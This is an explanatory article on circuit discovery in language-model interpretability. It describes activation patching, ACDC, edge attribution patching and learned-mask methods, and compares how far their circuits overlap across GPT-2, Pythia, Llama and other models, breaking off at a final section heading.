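# When circuit discovery methods disagree about which components explain a language model's behavior

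## What a circuit is and three ways of finding one

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computation produces its outputs. A circuit is a small set of the network's components and connections that a researcher proposes as the source of one behavior, such as completing a certain kind of sentence. Researchers found the first circuits in language models by hand. Since 2023, algorithms have done much of the searching, and different algorithms often return different circuits for the same model and behavior, partly because they search through different things and partly because they use different criteria for success.

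### The model as a graph

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and processes the vectors in a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Most work on circuits starts with GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

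A component does not hand its output directly to the next one. It adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and every later component takes the total as its input. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} y_j\Big),$$

where $y_0$ is the embedded text and $y_i$ is the output of the $i$-th component. Because the input is a plain sum, an experimenter can take it apart. The contribution of one head in layer 2 to the input of the MLP in layer 9 is a separate term, and it is possible to change that term and nothing else. Such a term is an edge. The whole model then becomes a graph with an edge from every component to every component downstream of it.

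An attention head uses its input to form queries and keys, which together determine how strongly one position draws on another, and values, which determine what information moves. The usual convention treats these as three separate inputs, each with its own edges. Counted this way, the 144 heads of GPT-2 small receive 31,320 edges, the 12 MLPs receive 1,014 and the final output receives 157. The total is 32,491, which is also the figure *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model about a hundred times larger, has 3.87 million edges. Any subset of the edges is a candidate circuit, and GPT-2 small has roughly $10^{9780}$ subsets, so every practical method relies on shortcuts.

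The graph can also be coarser or finer than this. Some studies work with whole heads and ignore individual edges, some split each head by token position, and some go down to single weights.

### The running task and activation patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification, the best-studied behavior in this literature. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John arrived at the shop, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". A short procedure solves the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

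Researchers mostly measure performance by the logit difference. A logit is the raw score the model assigns to a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

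Wang and colleagues traced the behavior by hand to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Some detect the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output. A few heads make the correct answer less likely. Others do little until an experimenter disables the main copying heads, then take over the copying.

The tool behind this work, and behind most of the automated methods, is activation patching. It needs a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is the ordinary one. The corrupted prompt has the same form but lacks the information that determines the answer; Hanna and colleagues, for instance, replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally probable. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe the procedure as three passes through the model:

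1. Run the clean prompt and store every internal activation.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store those activations too.
3. Run one of the prompts again, but swap in a single activation from the other run and let everything downstream recompute.

If a corrupted value on one edge makes the logit difference fall sharply in an otherwise clean run, the clean signal on that edge was necessary. Restoring one clean value in an otherwise corrupted run tests whether the signal is sufficient.

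Patching in a corrupted value is one way to ablate an edge, which means replacing its signal with something else. Three kinds of ablation are common. Zero ablation replaces the signal with zero, mean ablation with its average over a set of reference prompts, and resample (or interchange) ablation with its value on another input, usually the corrupted version of the prompt.

Researchers disagree about which replacement to use, and the choice affects which circuit a method returns. Wang and colleagues rejected zeros because later components may rely on the average value of a signal as a built-in constant. They instead used means over sentences with three unrelated names. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, preferred resampling, arguing that zeros and means both put the model into states that no real input produces.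 Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, defend zeros because, in their view, a patched-in activation still carries much of the original information, so only a zero removes the component.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit, an experimenter runs the model on clean prompts with the circuit's edges active and all other edges ablated. In Hanna and colleagues' notation, the input to component $v$ becomes

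$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u,$$

where $z_u$ is the output of the upstream component $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_e$ is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every edge in the circuit this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With none it is the model on the corrupted prompt.

Faithfulness is the degree to which behavior survives this treatment. Wang and colleagues compared average logit differences: their circuit fell short of the full model by 0.46 out of 3.56, so it recovered 87%. Tasks differ in their metrics and ranges, and Hanna and colleagues therefore normalize the score as

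$$\frac{m-b'}{b-b'},$$

where $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ the full model's performance on clean prompts and $b'$ its performance on corrupted ones. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the corrupted run, and 1 means that it matches the full model.

Scores can also exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out the heads working against the correct answer can produce a larger logit difference than the full model. Whether that is good depends on the circuit's purpose, so *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, computes two summaries across circuits ranging from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. The integrated circuit performance ratio is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, which favors methods that pick out whatever helps performance. The integrated circuit-model distance is the area between the curve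 and the line at 1. Zero is best, which suits a researcher who wants the whole mechanism, including the parts that hurt performance. Other studies use accuracy or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of logit differences. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the story. Suppose that a model contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, that do the same job, and that the answer comes out right if either works. Then $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, yet an explanation that mentions only $C_1$ is missing something the model uses. Wang and colleagues define completeness to catch such cases. Let $F$ be the average logit difference, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

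$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small, meaning that circuit and model should respond alike when both lose the same parts. In the example, take $K=C_1$. The circuit then has nothing left, while the model still answers correctly through $C_2$, and the large gap exposes the omission.

Any sizable circuit has too many subsets to check them all, so Wang and colleagues checked only some of them. Randomly chosen subsets and whole groups of heads gave small scores, but a search for the worst case found subsets with scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the most famous circuit in the field fails the strictest test its discoverers devised for it. Yu and colleagues use a test that needs less computation. They remove the entire circuit and check that the rest of the model performs at chance. This covers only the case $K=C$ of the original definition, so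 it detects a complete spare mechanism but can miss subtler gaps.

Minimality asks whether each member $v$ of the circuit is needed. Wang and colleagues require some subset $K$ of the other members for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. The subset matters because of redundancy. If the circuit contains both $C_1$ and $C_2$, removing one head from $C_1$ changes nothing as long as $C_2$ is there to cover for it, and the head's role shows only after $C_2$ has gone. In their own circuit every head passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference. Automated methods rarely run this test. They treat minimality as sparsity and look for as few edges as possible at a given level of faithfulness.

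### Ablation-based search

Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, automates what researchers had been doing by hand. It takes a set of clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold $\tau$, and starts with the full graph as its working circuit $H$.

1. Order the components from the output back to the input and take the first.
2. Choose one edge that enters this component and replace its signal with the corrupted value.
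3. Run the model and compute the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced circuit.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than $\tau$, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Repeat for the component's other incoming edges, then move to the next component, until none remain.

In symbols, with $G$ the full model and $H_{\text{new}}$ the circuit without the edge, the edge goes if

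$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H_{\text{new}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

A larger $\tau$ gives a smaller circuit.

Step 4 compares against the circuit left after all earlier deletions, so the result for an edge depends on which edges have already been removed. If two edges carry the same information, the first one tested looks unnecessary and the algorithm removes it. The second then looks essential, so the algorithm keeps it. If the algorithm had tested them in the opposite order, it would have kept the other edge. Conmy and colleagues treat the order as a setting (they go from later layers to earlier ones) and report one task on which it changed the results.

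They tested ACDC against circuits that researchers had already found by hand. In one task, the model sees a prompt like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and must supply a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had identified. They note that agreement with a human-found circuit is only moderate evidence, since those circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. They also found that the algorithm was sensitive to the choice of metric and threshold, and prone to miss heads that work against the right answer.

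The main practical drawback is cost. ACDC needs at least one forward pass per edge.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. The gradient of the loss at a given point in the model tells how steeply the loss changes if the signal there moves slightly. Multiply the slope by the distance between the clean and the corrupted signal, and the product predicts what a patch would do. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and named the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ and a clean prompt $s$, the score is

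$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(s),$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the clean and corrupted outputs of $u$, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. The loss can be the logit difference with its sign reversed.

All edges entering the same input share one gradient, and a single backward pass computes all the gradients. Scoring every edge for a pair of prompts therefore takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher averages the scores over many pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top $k$.

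The estimate is rough because a slope predicts the effect of a small change well, but the change from a clean to a corrupted activation is often large. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects in a small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak relation ($R^2$ = 0.27). Even so, EAP matched the circuits already found by human researchers better than ACDC did, on average across the tasks they tested.

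The approximation fails where the gradient is zero. If a small change to an edge has no effect on the loss, EAP scores the edge as unimportant, even if fully patching it would change the loss a lot. With KL divergence as the loss, every edge gets a score of zero, because the divergence between the unpatched model and itself is at its minimum, where all gradients are zero.

Hanna and colleagues' remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two prompts. They call the method EAP-IG, for integrated gradients, a technique that they borrowed from work on the importance of input words. Writing $s$ and $s'$ for the embedded clean and corrupted prompts, the score becomes

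$$(z'_u-z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\Big(s'+\tfrac{k}{m}(s-s')\Big).$$

EAP-IG uses the same activation difference as EAP but replaces the gradient at one end of the path with an average along the path. Five steps were enough in practice, so the method still takes little compute. On the six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tried, its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's. A variant blends the components' activations instead of the embedded prompts. Recent papers call the original EAP-IG-inputs and the variant EAP-IG-activations.

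To turn scores into a circuit, Hanna and colleagues select edges greedily, because this gave more faithful circuits than taking the top $k$, and then drop any component with no incoming or no outgoing edges. With either selection method, an edge's score describes the effect of changing that edge alone in an otherwise intact model. EAP and EAP-IG lack ACDC's running comparison, so they do not depend on the order of testing, but they also do not account for how deleting one edge changes the importance of the next.

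### Learned masks

Learned-mask methods treat the search for a circuit as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge gets a number between 0 and 1. Gradient descent sets all the numbers together, so the choice of one edge can depend on the others. Conmy and colleagues had already adapted an earlier method of this kind, Subnetwork Probing, which places masks on components.

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, places them on edges. The number $z_{ji}$ blends the clean and corrupted signals, so that component $i$ receives $z_{ji}\,y_j+(1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j$ from component $j$, where $\tilde y_j$ is the corrupted output. At 1 the edge is intact, and at 0 it is fully ablated. The training loss is

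$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}+\lambda_1(t-s)+\lambda_2(t-s)^2.$$

The first term is the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the circuit's. The other two penalize the distance between the current sparsity $s$ (the share of edges removed) and a target $t$, which rises during training. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are updated by gradient ascent, so the penalty grows when sparsity is below the target. A second set of masks can remove all of a component's outgoing edges at once; without it, high sparsity was difficult to reach in training.

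Such a mask can give an edge a fractional value, but a circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out. Edge Pruning makes the mask mostly binary during training by drawing its values from a "hard concrete" distribution, which is stretched to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and then clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so that many values land exactly on 0 or 1. It then rounds the remaining values, searching for the cutoff at which the fraction of edges kept equals the average mask value. This cutoff usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8.

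DiscoGP, from Yu and colleagues, differs in both the ablation and the loss. A masked edge contributes zero, so the circuit must do the task without leftover signals from anywhere else. (Later papers call a subgraph that can do this a sheaf.) The method can mask individual weights along with edges. Its loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}+\lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}.$$

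$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}}$ is low when the circuit assigns high probability to the full model's answer. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}}$ is low when the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ grows with the expected share of weights and edges left on. The user chooses the constants $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_s$, which set the trade-off.

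DiscoGP also hardens the mask differently. For each mask entry, it learns a number $l_i$, adds random noise and maps the result to a soft score $s_i$ between 0 and 1. The forward pass uses 1 if $s_i$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The backward pass computes gradients as if the forward pass had used the soft score, a technique called a straight-through estimator. The circuit is therefore already hard during training.

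Bhaskar and colleagues compared the cost of the three approaches on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, using one H100 graphics processor and removing 96.6% of the edges:

| Method | Time, 200 examples | KL divergence | Time, 100,000 examples | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 18,783 s | 0.92 | not run | not run |
| EAP | 21 s | 3.47 | 12,260 s | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 0.25 | 3,042 s | 0.20 |

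The times are informative, but the divergences need more caution because Edge Pruning trains on divergence, while EAP cannot use it. Large models also take a lot of computation, with each CodeLlama-13B circuit requiring about 35 hours on 32 such processors.

### Which methods are in use in 2026

All of these algorithms date from 2023 and 2024 and are still in use, but attribution patching has become the default. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and learned masks did best at locating circuits on their benchmark. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, call EAP-IG the state of the art and propose a successor, CEAP, that weights each gradient along the path by how far the activation moves at that step. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, chose EAP and its variants for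 a study of stability partly because they are widely used. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the benchmark's attribution methods but changes the rule for computing the gradients.

Researchers also combine methods from different families. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition built on the same benchmark. One team used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, then averaged the result with the scores of three EAP variants. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, this raised the performance ratio to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs alone, but the circuit-model distance stayed at 0.03. Another team recomputed the scores on resampled prompts and removed edges whose sign kept changing.

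Researchers still use ACDC when they have enough compute to run it. Bayat Makou and colleagues used it in 2026 to extract 75 circuits from five models of the open Pythia family, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to models that process sound. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues also build on DiscoGP, but they mask only edges, not weights. They report their main results on GPT-2, the only model that all the earlier methods support.

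## How much the circuits overlap

Circuit discovery methods can disagree even when every calculation is exact and the data contain no noise. Two edges are enough to show this. Let them carry the signals $a$ and $b$ into a component, and let the model's output be

$$f(a,b)=a+b-ab.$$

Both signals are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. The output is their logical OR, so it is 1 if at least one signal is 1 and 0 otherwise.

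EAP multiplies the change in each signal by the slope at the clean prompt. The slope of $f$ with respect to $a$ is $1-b$, which is 0 when $b=1$, and the slope with respect to $b$ is 0 for the same reason, so both edges score 0. Exact patching of one edge at a time would also give two zeros, because corrupting $a$ alone leaves the output at $f(0,1)=1$, and the same holds for $b$. The zeros therefore don't result from the linear approximation.

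EAP-IG averages the slope along the path from the corrupted to the clean prompt. At a fraction $t$ of the way, both signals equal $t$ and both slopes equal $1-t$, so the average is

$$\int_0^1(1-t)\,dt=\tfrac12.$$

Both edges score 1/2, and the two scores add up to 1, the full drop in output when both signals are corrupted. With only five steps, the sum for each edge comes to 0.4.

ACDC deletes the first edge it tests because the output stays at 1 without it. It then keeps the second, so the circuit consists of whichever edge it tests last.

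A learned mask gives the edges values $z_a$ and $z_b$ between 0 and 1. Here the blended signals equal the mask values, so the output falls short of 1 by $(1-z_a)(1-z_b)$. With a penalty $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each edge kept, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-z_a)(1-z_b)+\lambda(z_a+z_b).$$

Keeping both edges gives a loss of $2\lambda$, keeping neither gives 1, and keeping only one gives $\lambda$, so there are two equally good solutions. Gradient descent raises $z_a$ at the rate $(1-z_b)-\lambda$ and $z_b$ at the rate $(1-z_a)-\lambda$, so the gap $z_a-z_b$ grows at a rate equal to its size. The edge that starts with the slightly higher value ends at 1 and the other ends at 0, so which edge is kept depends on the random seed.

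| Method | Scores or mask values | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0 and 0 | neither edge |
| EAP-IG | 1/2 and 1/2 | both edges |
| ACDC | none | the edge visited last |
| Sparse learned mask | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | one edge, chosen by the seed |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built a gate of this kind into a one-layer toy transformer and ran three of the methods on it. EAP found neither of the gate's two edges. ACDC and Edge Pruning each found one, but which one depended on the search order in ACDC and on the initial mask values in Edge Pruning. They also identified edges in GPT-2 small that behave the same way on indirect object identification. With two such edges intact, the component receiving them had an effect on the output of 0.28 (in KL divergence). Ablating one edge reduced the effect to 0.27, and ablating both reduced it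 to 0. Edges entering the same gate mostly came from heads with the same function, which suggests that they can substitute for one another.

### Jaccard overlap and its baselines

Most studies measure agreement between two circuits by Jaccard overlap, also known as intersection over union (IoU). For circuits with edge sets $A$ and $B$,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

$J$ is 0 if the circuits share no edges and 1 if they are identical. In the example, $J$ is 1/2 for ACDC and EAP-IG, but it can be 0 for two runs of the learned mask. When two circuits of equal size partly overlap, $J$ is smaller than the fraction $s$ of edges they share, because $J=s/(2-s)$. Such circuits score 1/3 if they share half their edges and must share two thirds to score 1/2.

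Some overlap arises by chance. Suppose that two circuits each take $k$ edges at random from a model with $|E|$ edges. Each edge of the first circuit then has a probability of $k/|E|$ of belonging to the second, so the two share about $k^2/|E|$ edges. Their union has about $2k-k^2/|E|$ edges, and the ratio is

$$\frac{k}{2|E|-k}.$$

Two random 200-edge circuits in GPT-2 small have an expected Jaccard similarity (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) of 0.003, or about one shared edge. For random circuits that each contain a third of a model's edges, the expected similarity is 0.2. The same score can therefore be far above chance for sparse circuits and no better than chance for dense ones.

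Hanna and colleagues turn the idea into a significance test. If two random circuits have $n$ and $K$ edges out of $N$, the probability that they share exactly $k$ is

$$\frac{\binom{K}{k}\binom{N-K}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}},$$

and adding up the probabilities for the observed overlap and everything above it gives the p-value.

Random circuits are a lenient baseline because some edges appear in the circuits for very different tasks. The edge from the input embedding to the first MLP, for example, is often crucial. When Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for different tasks in GPT-2 small, most pairs had an edge overlap of between 0.05 and 0.15. An overlap of 0.1 between two methods on one task can therefore be about thirty times the chance level, yet no higher than the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks. Components overlap more than edges do, with every pair of tasks reaching at least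 0.25. A model has far fewer components than edges, and two circuits can use the same heads but connect them differently.

The overlap score also depends on the circuits' sizes. If $A$ has fewer edges than $B$, their overlap cannot exceed $|A|/|B|$. A circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside a circuit of 100 scores 0.1, even though the two methods agree on all 10 edges. A low score can therefore mean that the methods chose different edges, or only that one kept fewer.

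### Overlap and faithfulness

Early evaluations compared each method's circuit with one that researchers had found by hand, not with the other methods' circuits. Syed and colleagues did this when they judged EAP to be better than ACDC, and Bhaskar and colleagues did it for Edge Pruning and ACDC. The hand-found circuits list components, not edges, so Bhaskar and colleagues counted a component as found if the method's circuit included at least one of its edges. Edge Pruning agreed slightly better with the hand-found circuit on indirect object identification, and ACDC agreed slightly better on predicting a later year.

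Such results put no useful lower limit on the overlap between the methods. If the reference has 100 edges and two methods each find a different half of it, each method's overlap with the reference is 0.5, but their overlap with each other is 0. Bhaskar and colleagues also distrust references found by hand because researchers ablate one part at a time and can miss interactions, which is the weakness that the OR gate exposes.

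High overlap with a reference circuit does not guarantee that a circuit works either. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the components in the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for the year task reached 51%. In a third task, subject-verb agreement, the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. At around 250 edges, EAP's circuit for this task overlapped more with the exact-patching circuit than EAP-IG's did, but it was much less faithful. This is probably because it lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP, which Jaccard overlap counts the same as any other edge.

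The same study ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Across pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness correlated at more than 0.8, but overlap was informative mainly when it was very high or very low. The circuit for naming a word's category and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit was 61% faithful on the country task, while the country circuit was only 20% faithful on the category task. A symmetric measure can't predict both numbers because it gives the same value in either direction. Hanna and colleagues also tried recall, the share of one circuit that the other contains, which depends on the direction of comparison. Recall captured some of the asymmetry but overestimated the similarity of other pairs. They suggest weighting edges by importance, which would require researchers to publish edge scores along with their circuits.

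Low overlap also doesn't show that one of the circuits is bad. In the OR example, each edge alone is a perfectly faithful circuit, and the two circuits have an overlap of 0. Chen, Jin and colleagues found a larger example in GPT-2 small by adding to DiscoGP's loss a penalty for reusing edges. Their two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both complete every indirect-object prompt correctly and have an overlap of 0.041. Random circuits of those sizes would have an overlap of about 0.02.

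A ranking on the MIB benchmark doesn't measure how much circuits overlap, because two methods can get the same faithfulness score whether their circuits share all their edges or none.

### Variants of attribution patching

Méloux and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of settings. They ran seven versions of attribution patching on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The versions differ in the estimator, in how they combine scores across prompts (sum or median), and in what replaces an ablated signal (its corrupted value, its mean, or its mean at each token position). One estimator, "clean-corrupted", averages the gradients at only the two ends of the path. For each task, the researchers took the median of the seven circuits and computed its overlap with each of them. The table gives the number of edges, then the overlap with the median circuit.

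| Estimator, combination, stand-in | Later year | Indirect object | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted | 23; 0.42 | 3; 0.29 | 18; 0.54 |
| EAP-IG-activations, sum, corrupted | 17; 0.10 | 12; 0.13 | 24; 0.53 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, median, corrupted | 10; 0.09 | 6; 1.00 | 21; 0.84 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, sum, mean | 28; 1.00 | 7; 0.18 | 24; 0.96 |
| EAP-IG-inputs, sum, mean by position | 33; 0.30 | 6; 1.00 | 22; 0.81 |
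| EAP-IG-inputs, sum, corrupted | 16; 0.57 | 7; 0.18 | 25; 1.00 |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, corrupted | 16; 0.42 | 9; 0.07 | 16; 0.58 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the variants do not converge on one circuit. The table supports this for the first two tasks. In the year task, changing the stand-in from the mean to the corrupted value and the combination from sum to median lowers the overlap from 1 to 0.09. On subject-verb agreement, however, the overlap is at least 0.53 in every setting.

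The circuits are so small that readers can work out the number of shared edges from the table, which changes how some of the low scores look. The lowest score, 0.07, is for circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge. A second shared edge would have roughly doubled it. The 0.57 in the year task is for circuits of 16 and 28 edges, and 16/28 is 0.57, so the larger circuit contains the whole of the smaller one. The 0.09 is a real disagreement, because a circuit of 10 edges shares only three with one of 28. If the larger circuit had contained all 10, the score would have been 0.36.

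The same experiment on the base model, Llama-3.2-1B, produced an even more misleading score. For indirect object identification, the clean-corrupted circuit has 448 edges and the median circuit has seven. All seven are in the larger circuit, yet the overlap is 0.016, the lowest nonzero score in the study's tables of settings.

Most of the Llama circuits also do not work well. The study measures error as the share of prompts on which circuit and model give different answers. On the chat model, this error is at least 0.69 for every indirect-object circuit and at least 0.73 for every agreement circuit. On the year task, six of the seven circuits have much lower errors, about 0.20. But the five circuits that use corrupted stand-ins, with 10 to 23 edges, have identical errors and KL divergences to two digits. Perhaps these few edges hardly affect the output, and the scores mainly reflect how the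 model behaves when almost everything is ablated. If so, the table shows how unstable the selection of edges is, but not that several different circuits explain the behavior.

The comparison is cleaner for GPT-2 small, with errors of 0.10 to 0.14 on indirect object identification. Three of the seven settings return the same 20 edges, and three others overlap with them by 0.39 to 0.78. The seventh, EAP-IG-activations, returns five edges, only one of which is among the 20 (an overlap of 0.04).

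Méloux and colleagues also varied all the settings and the sample of prompts at once, producing 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. About 98.6% of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in none of the circuits. The circuits differed on most of the other 464 edges, of which 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and only seven in more than 80%.

Comparing larger circuits gives a result that does not depend on one or two edges. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied how chat models grade text. Their main method, PEAP, is a form of EAP that also scores connections between token positions. They compared it with LRPEAP, a variant that replaces ordinary gradients with the rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing a network's output among its parts. They kept 200 edges from each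 method on each of ten tasks.

The average edge overlap was 0.43 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.41 in Gemma-3-12B, which means that the two methods' circuits shared about 60% of their edges. Overlap on individual tasks ranged from 0.20 to 0.60, while random selections from the methods' own candidate edges almost never overlapped by more than 0.06. Component overlap averaged about 0.55, and both methods concentrated on the same middle and late layers. This agreement is substantial, but it does not prove that the circuits are good. On the Yelp review rating task, the two Gemma circuits overlapped by 0.50, even though PEAP's circuit recovered almost none of the model's behavior.

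The Jaccard score can also measure how consistent a single method's circuits are. Wu and colleagues report that CEAP's circuits agree with one another at least as well as EAP-IG's do, but are not consistently more faithful. They add that a method could score perfectly on consistency by returning the same circuit for every task.

### Ablation-based search against attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effects that ablation measures directly, so the simplest test is to compare the estimates with the measurements. Hanna and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small by patching every edge individually. EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's advantage in identifying the top edges was mostly confined to the first 50. Farther down the list, where circuits of several hundred edges get most of their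 edges, EAP-IG's choices generally overlapped with those of exact patching no more than EAP's did.

Exact patching still tests each edge alone, while ACDC tests each edge after removing those it has already rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with both EAP and EAP-IG in five Pythia models. In their task, five words from earlier in a sequence recur, and the model must copy the word that followed them the first time. They used five sets of prompts, four with words from a given frequency range and one with a mixture, and drew each set three times, which gave 15 ACDC circuits per model. For each ACDC circuit, they ranked all edges by attribution score and kept as many as ACDC had kept, so that the circuits they compared were the same size. The chance levels below come from the formula given earlier.

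| Pythia model | Share of edges kept | Chance overlap | EAP and ACDC | EAP-IG and ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The overlaps are all well above chance, but in the four larger models the methods share only 40% to 59% of their edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that overlap falls as models grow. It follows circuit density, the share of edges kept, even more closely. Ranking the models by density gives the same order as ranking them by overlap, including for the 1B model, which is out of order when the models are ranked by size. Part of this relationship is due to chance, since denser circuits would share more edges even if the edges were picked at random. Relative to chance, EAP-IG's agreement with ACDC is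 weakest in the smallest model, at about 3 times the random level, and strongest in the largest, at about 20 times.

The two methods agree most on edges that ACDC kept for all five sets of prompts. Only 20% to 32% of these edges ranked below EAP-IG's cutoff, compared with 59% to 84% of the edges that ACDC kept for just one set. Much of the disagreement between the methods therefore concerns edges that ACDC keeps for some sets of prompts but not others.

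In the four larger models, however, matching the number of edges means comparing a circuit that does the task with a set of edges that mostly does not. At ACDC's size, EAP-IG's circuits retain only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's retain 79% to 99%. The selection rule may be partly responsible, because the top-scoring edges do not necessarily connect. Matching on faithfulness would also distort the comparison, because EAP-IG needs three to five times as many edges as ACDC in the larger models to reach even half of the full model's accuracy. At that ratio, the overlap could not exceed 0.2 to 0.33 even if EAP-IG's circuit contained all of ACDC's.

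Feldhus and colleagues found far less agreement when they added ACDC to their own comparison. They used one dataset, in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with two answer formats. Each of the three methods kept 200 edges. All three ran on the same ten pairs of prompts, because ACDC needed too much compute to run on more.

| Methods | Qwen, edges | Qwen, components | Gemma, edges | Gemma, components |
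|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEAP and LRPEAP | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| PEAP and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| LRPEAP and ACDC | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

An overlap of 0.03 means about 12 shared edges out of 200, and only 6 to 10 edges appeared in all three circuits. These figures are still about 8 to 18 times the level that random selection would rarely exceed. In Gemma, the components ACDC finds overlap with those from the gradient methods almost as much as the gradient methods' components overlap with each other, so the circuits differ mainly in how the components connect. In Qwen, the circuits also differ in which components they include.

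Feldhus and colleagues expected the gap because the algorithms work so differently. The small number of prompts probably also contributes. On the same dataset and formats, but with the full set of prompts, PEAP and LRPEAP overlapped by about 0.44 in Qwen and 0.54 in Gemma. With ten pairs, the overlap fell to 0.31 and 0.21. If using so few prompts can remove more than half of the overlap between two closely related methods, it may also explain some of ACDC's low overlap with the others. The Pythia study ran ACDC on 64 to 256 examples per circuit.

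### Why there is no overall rate

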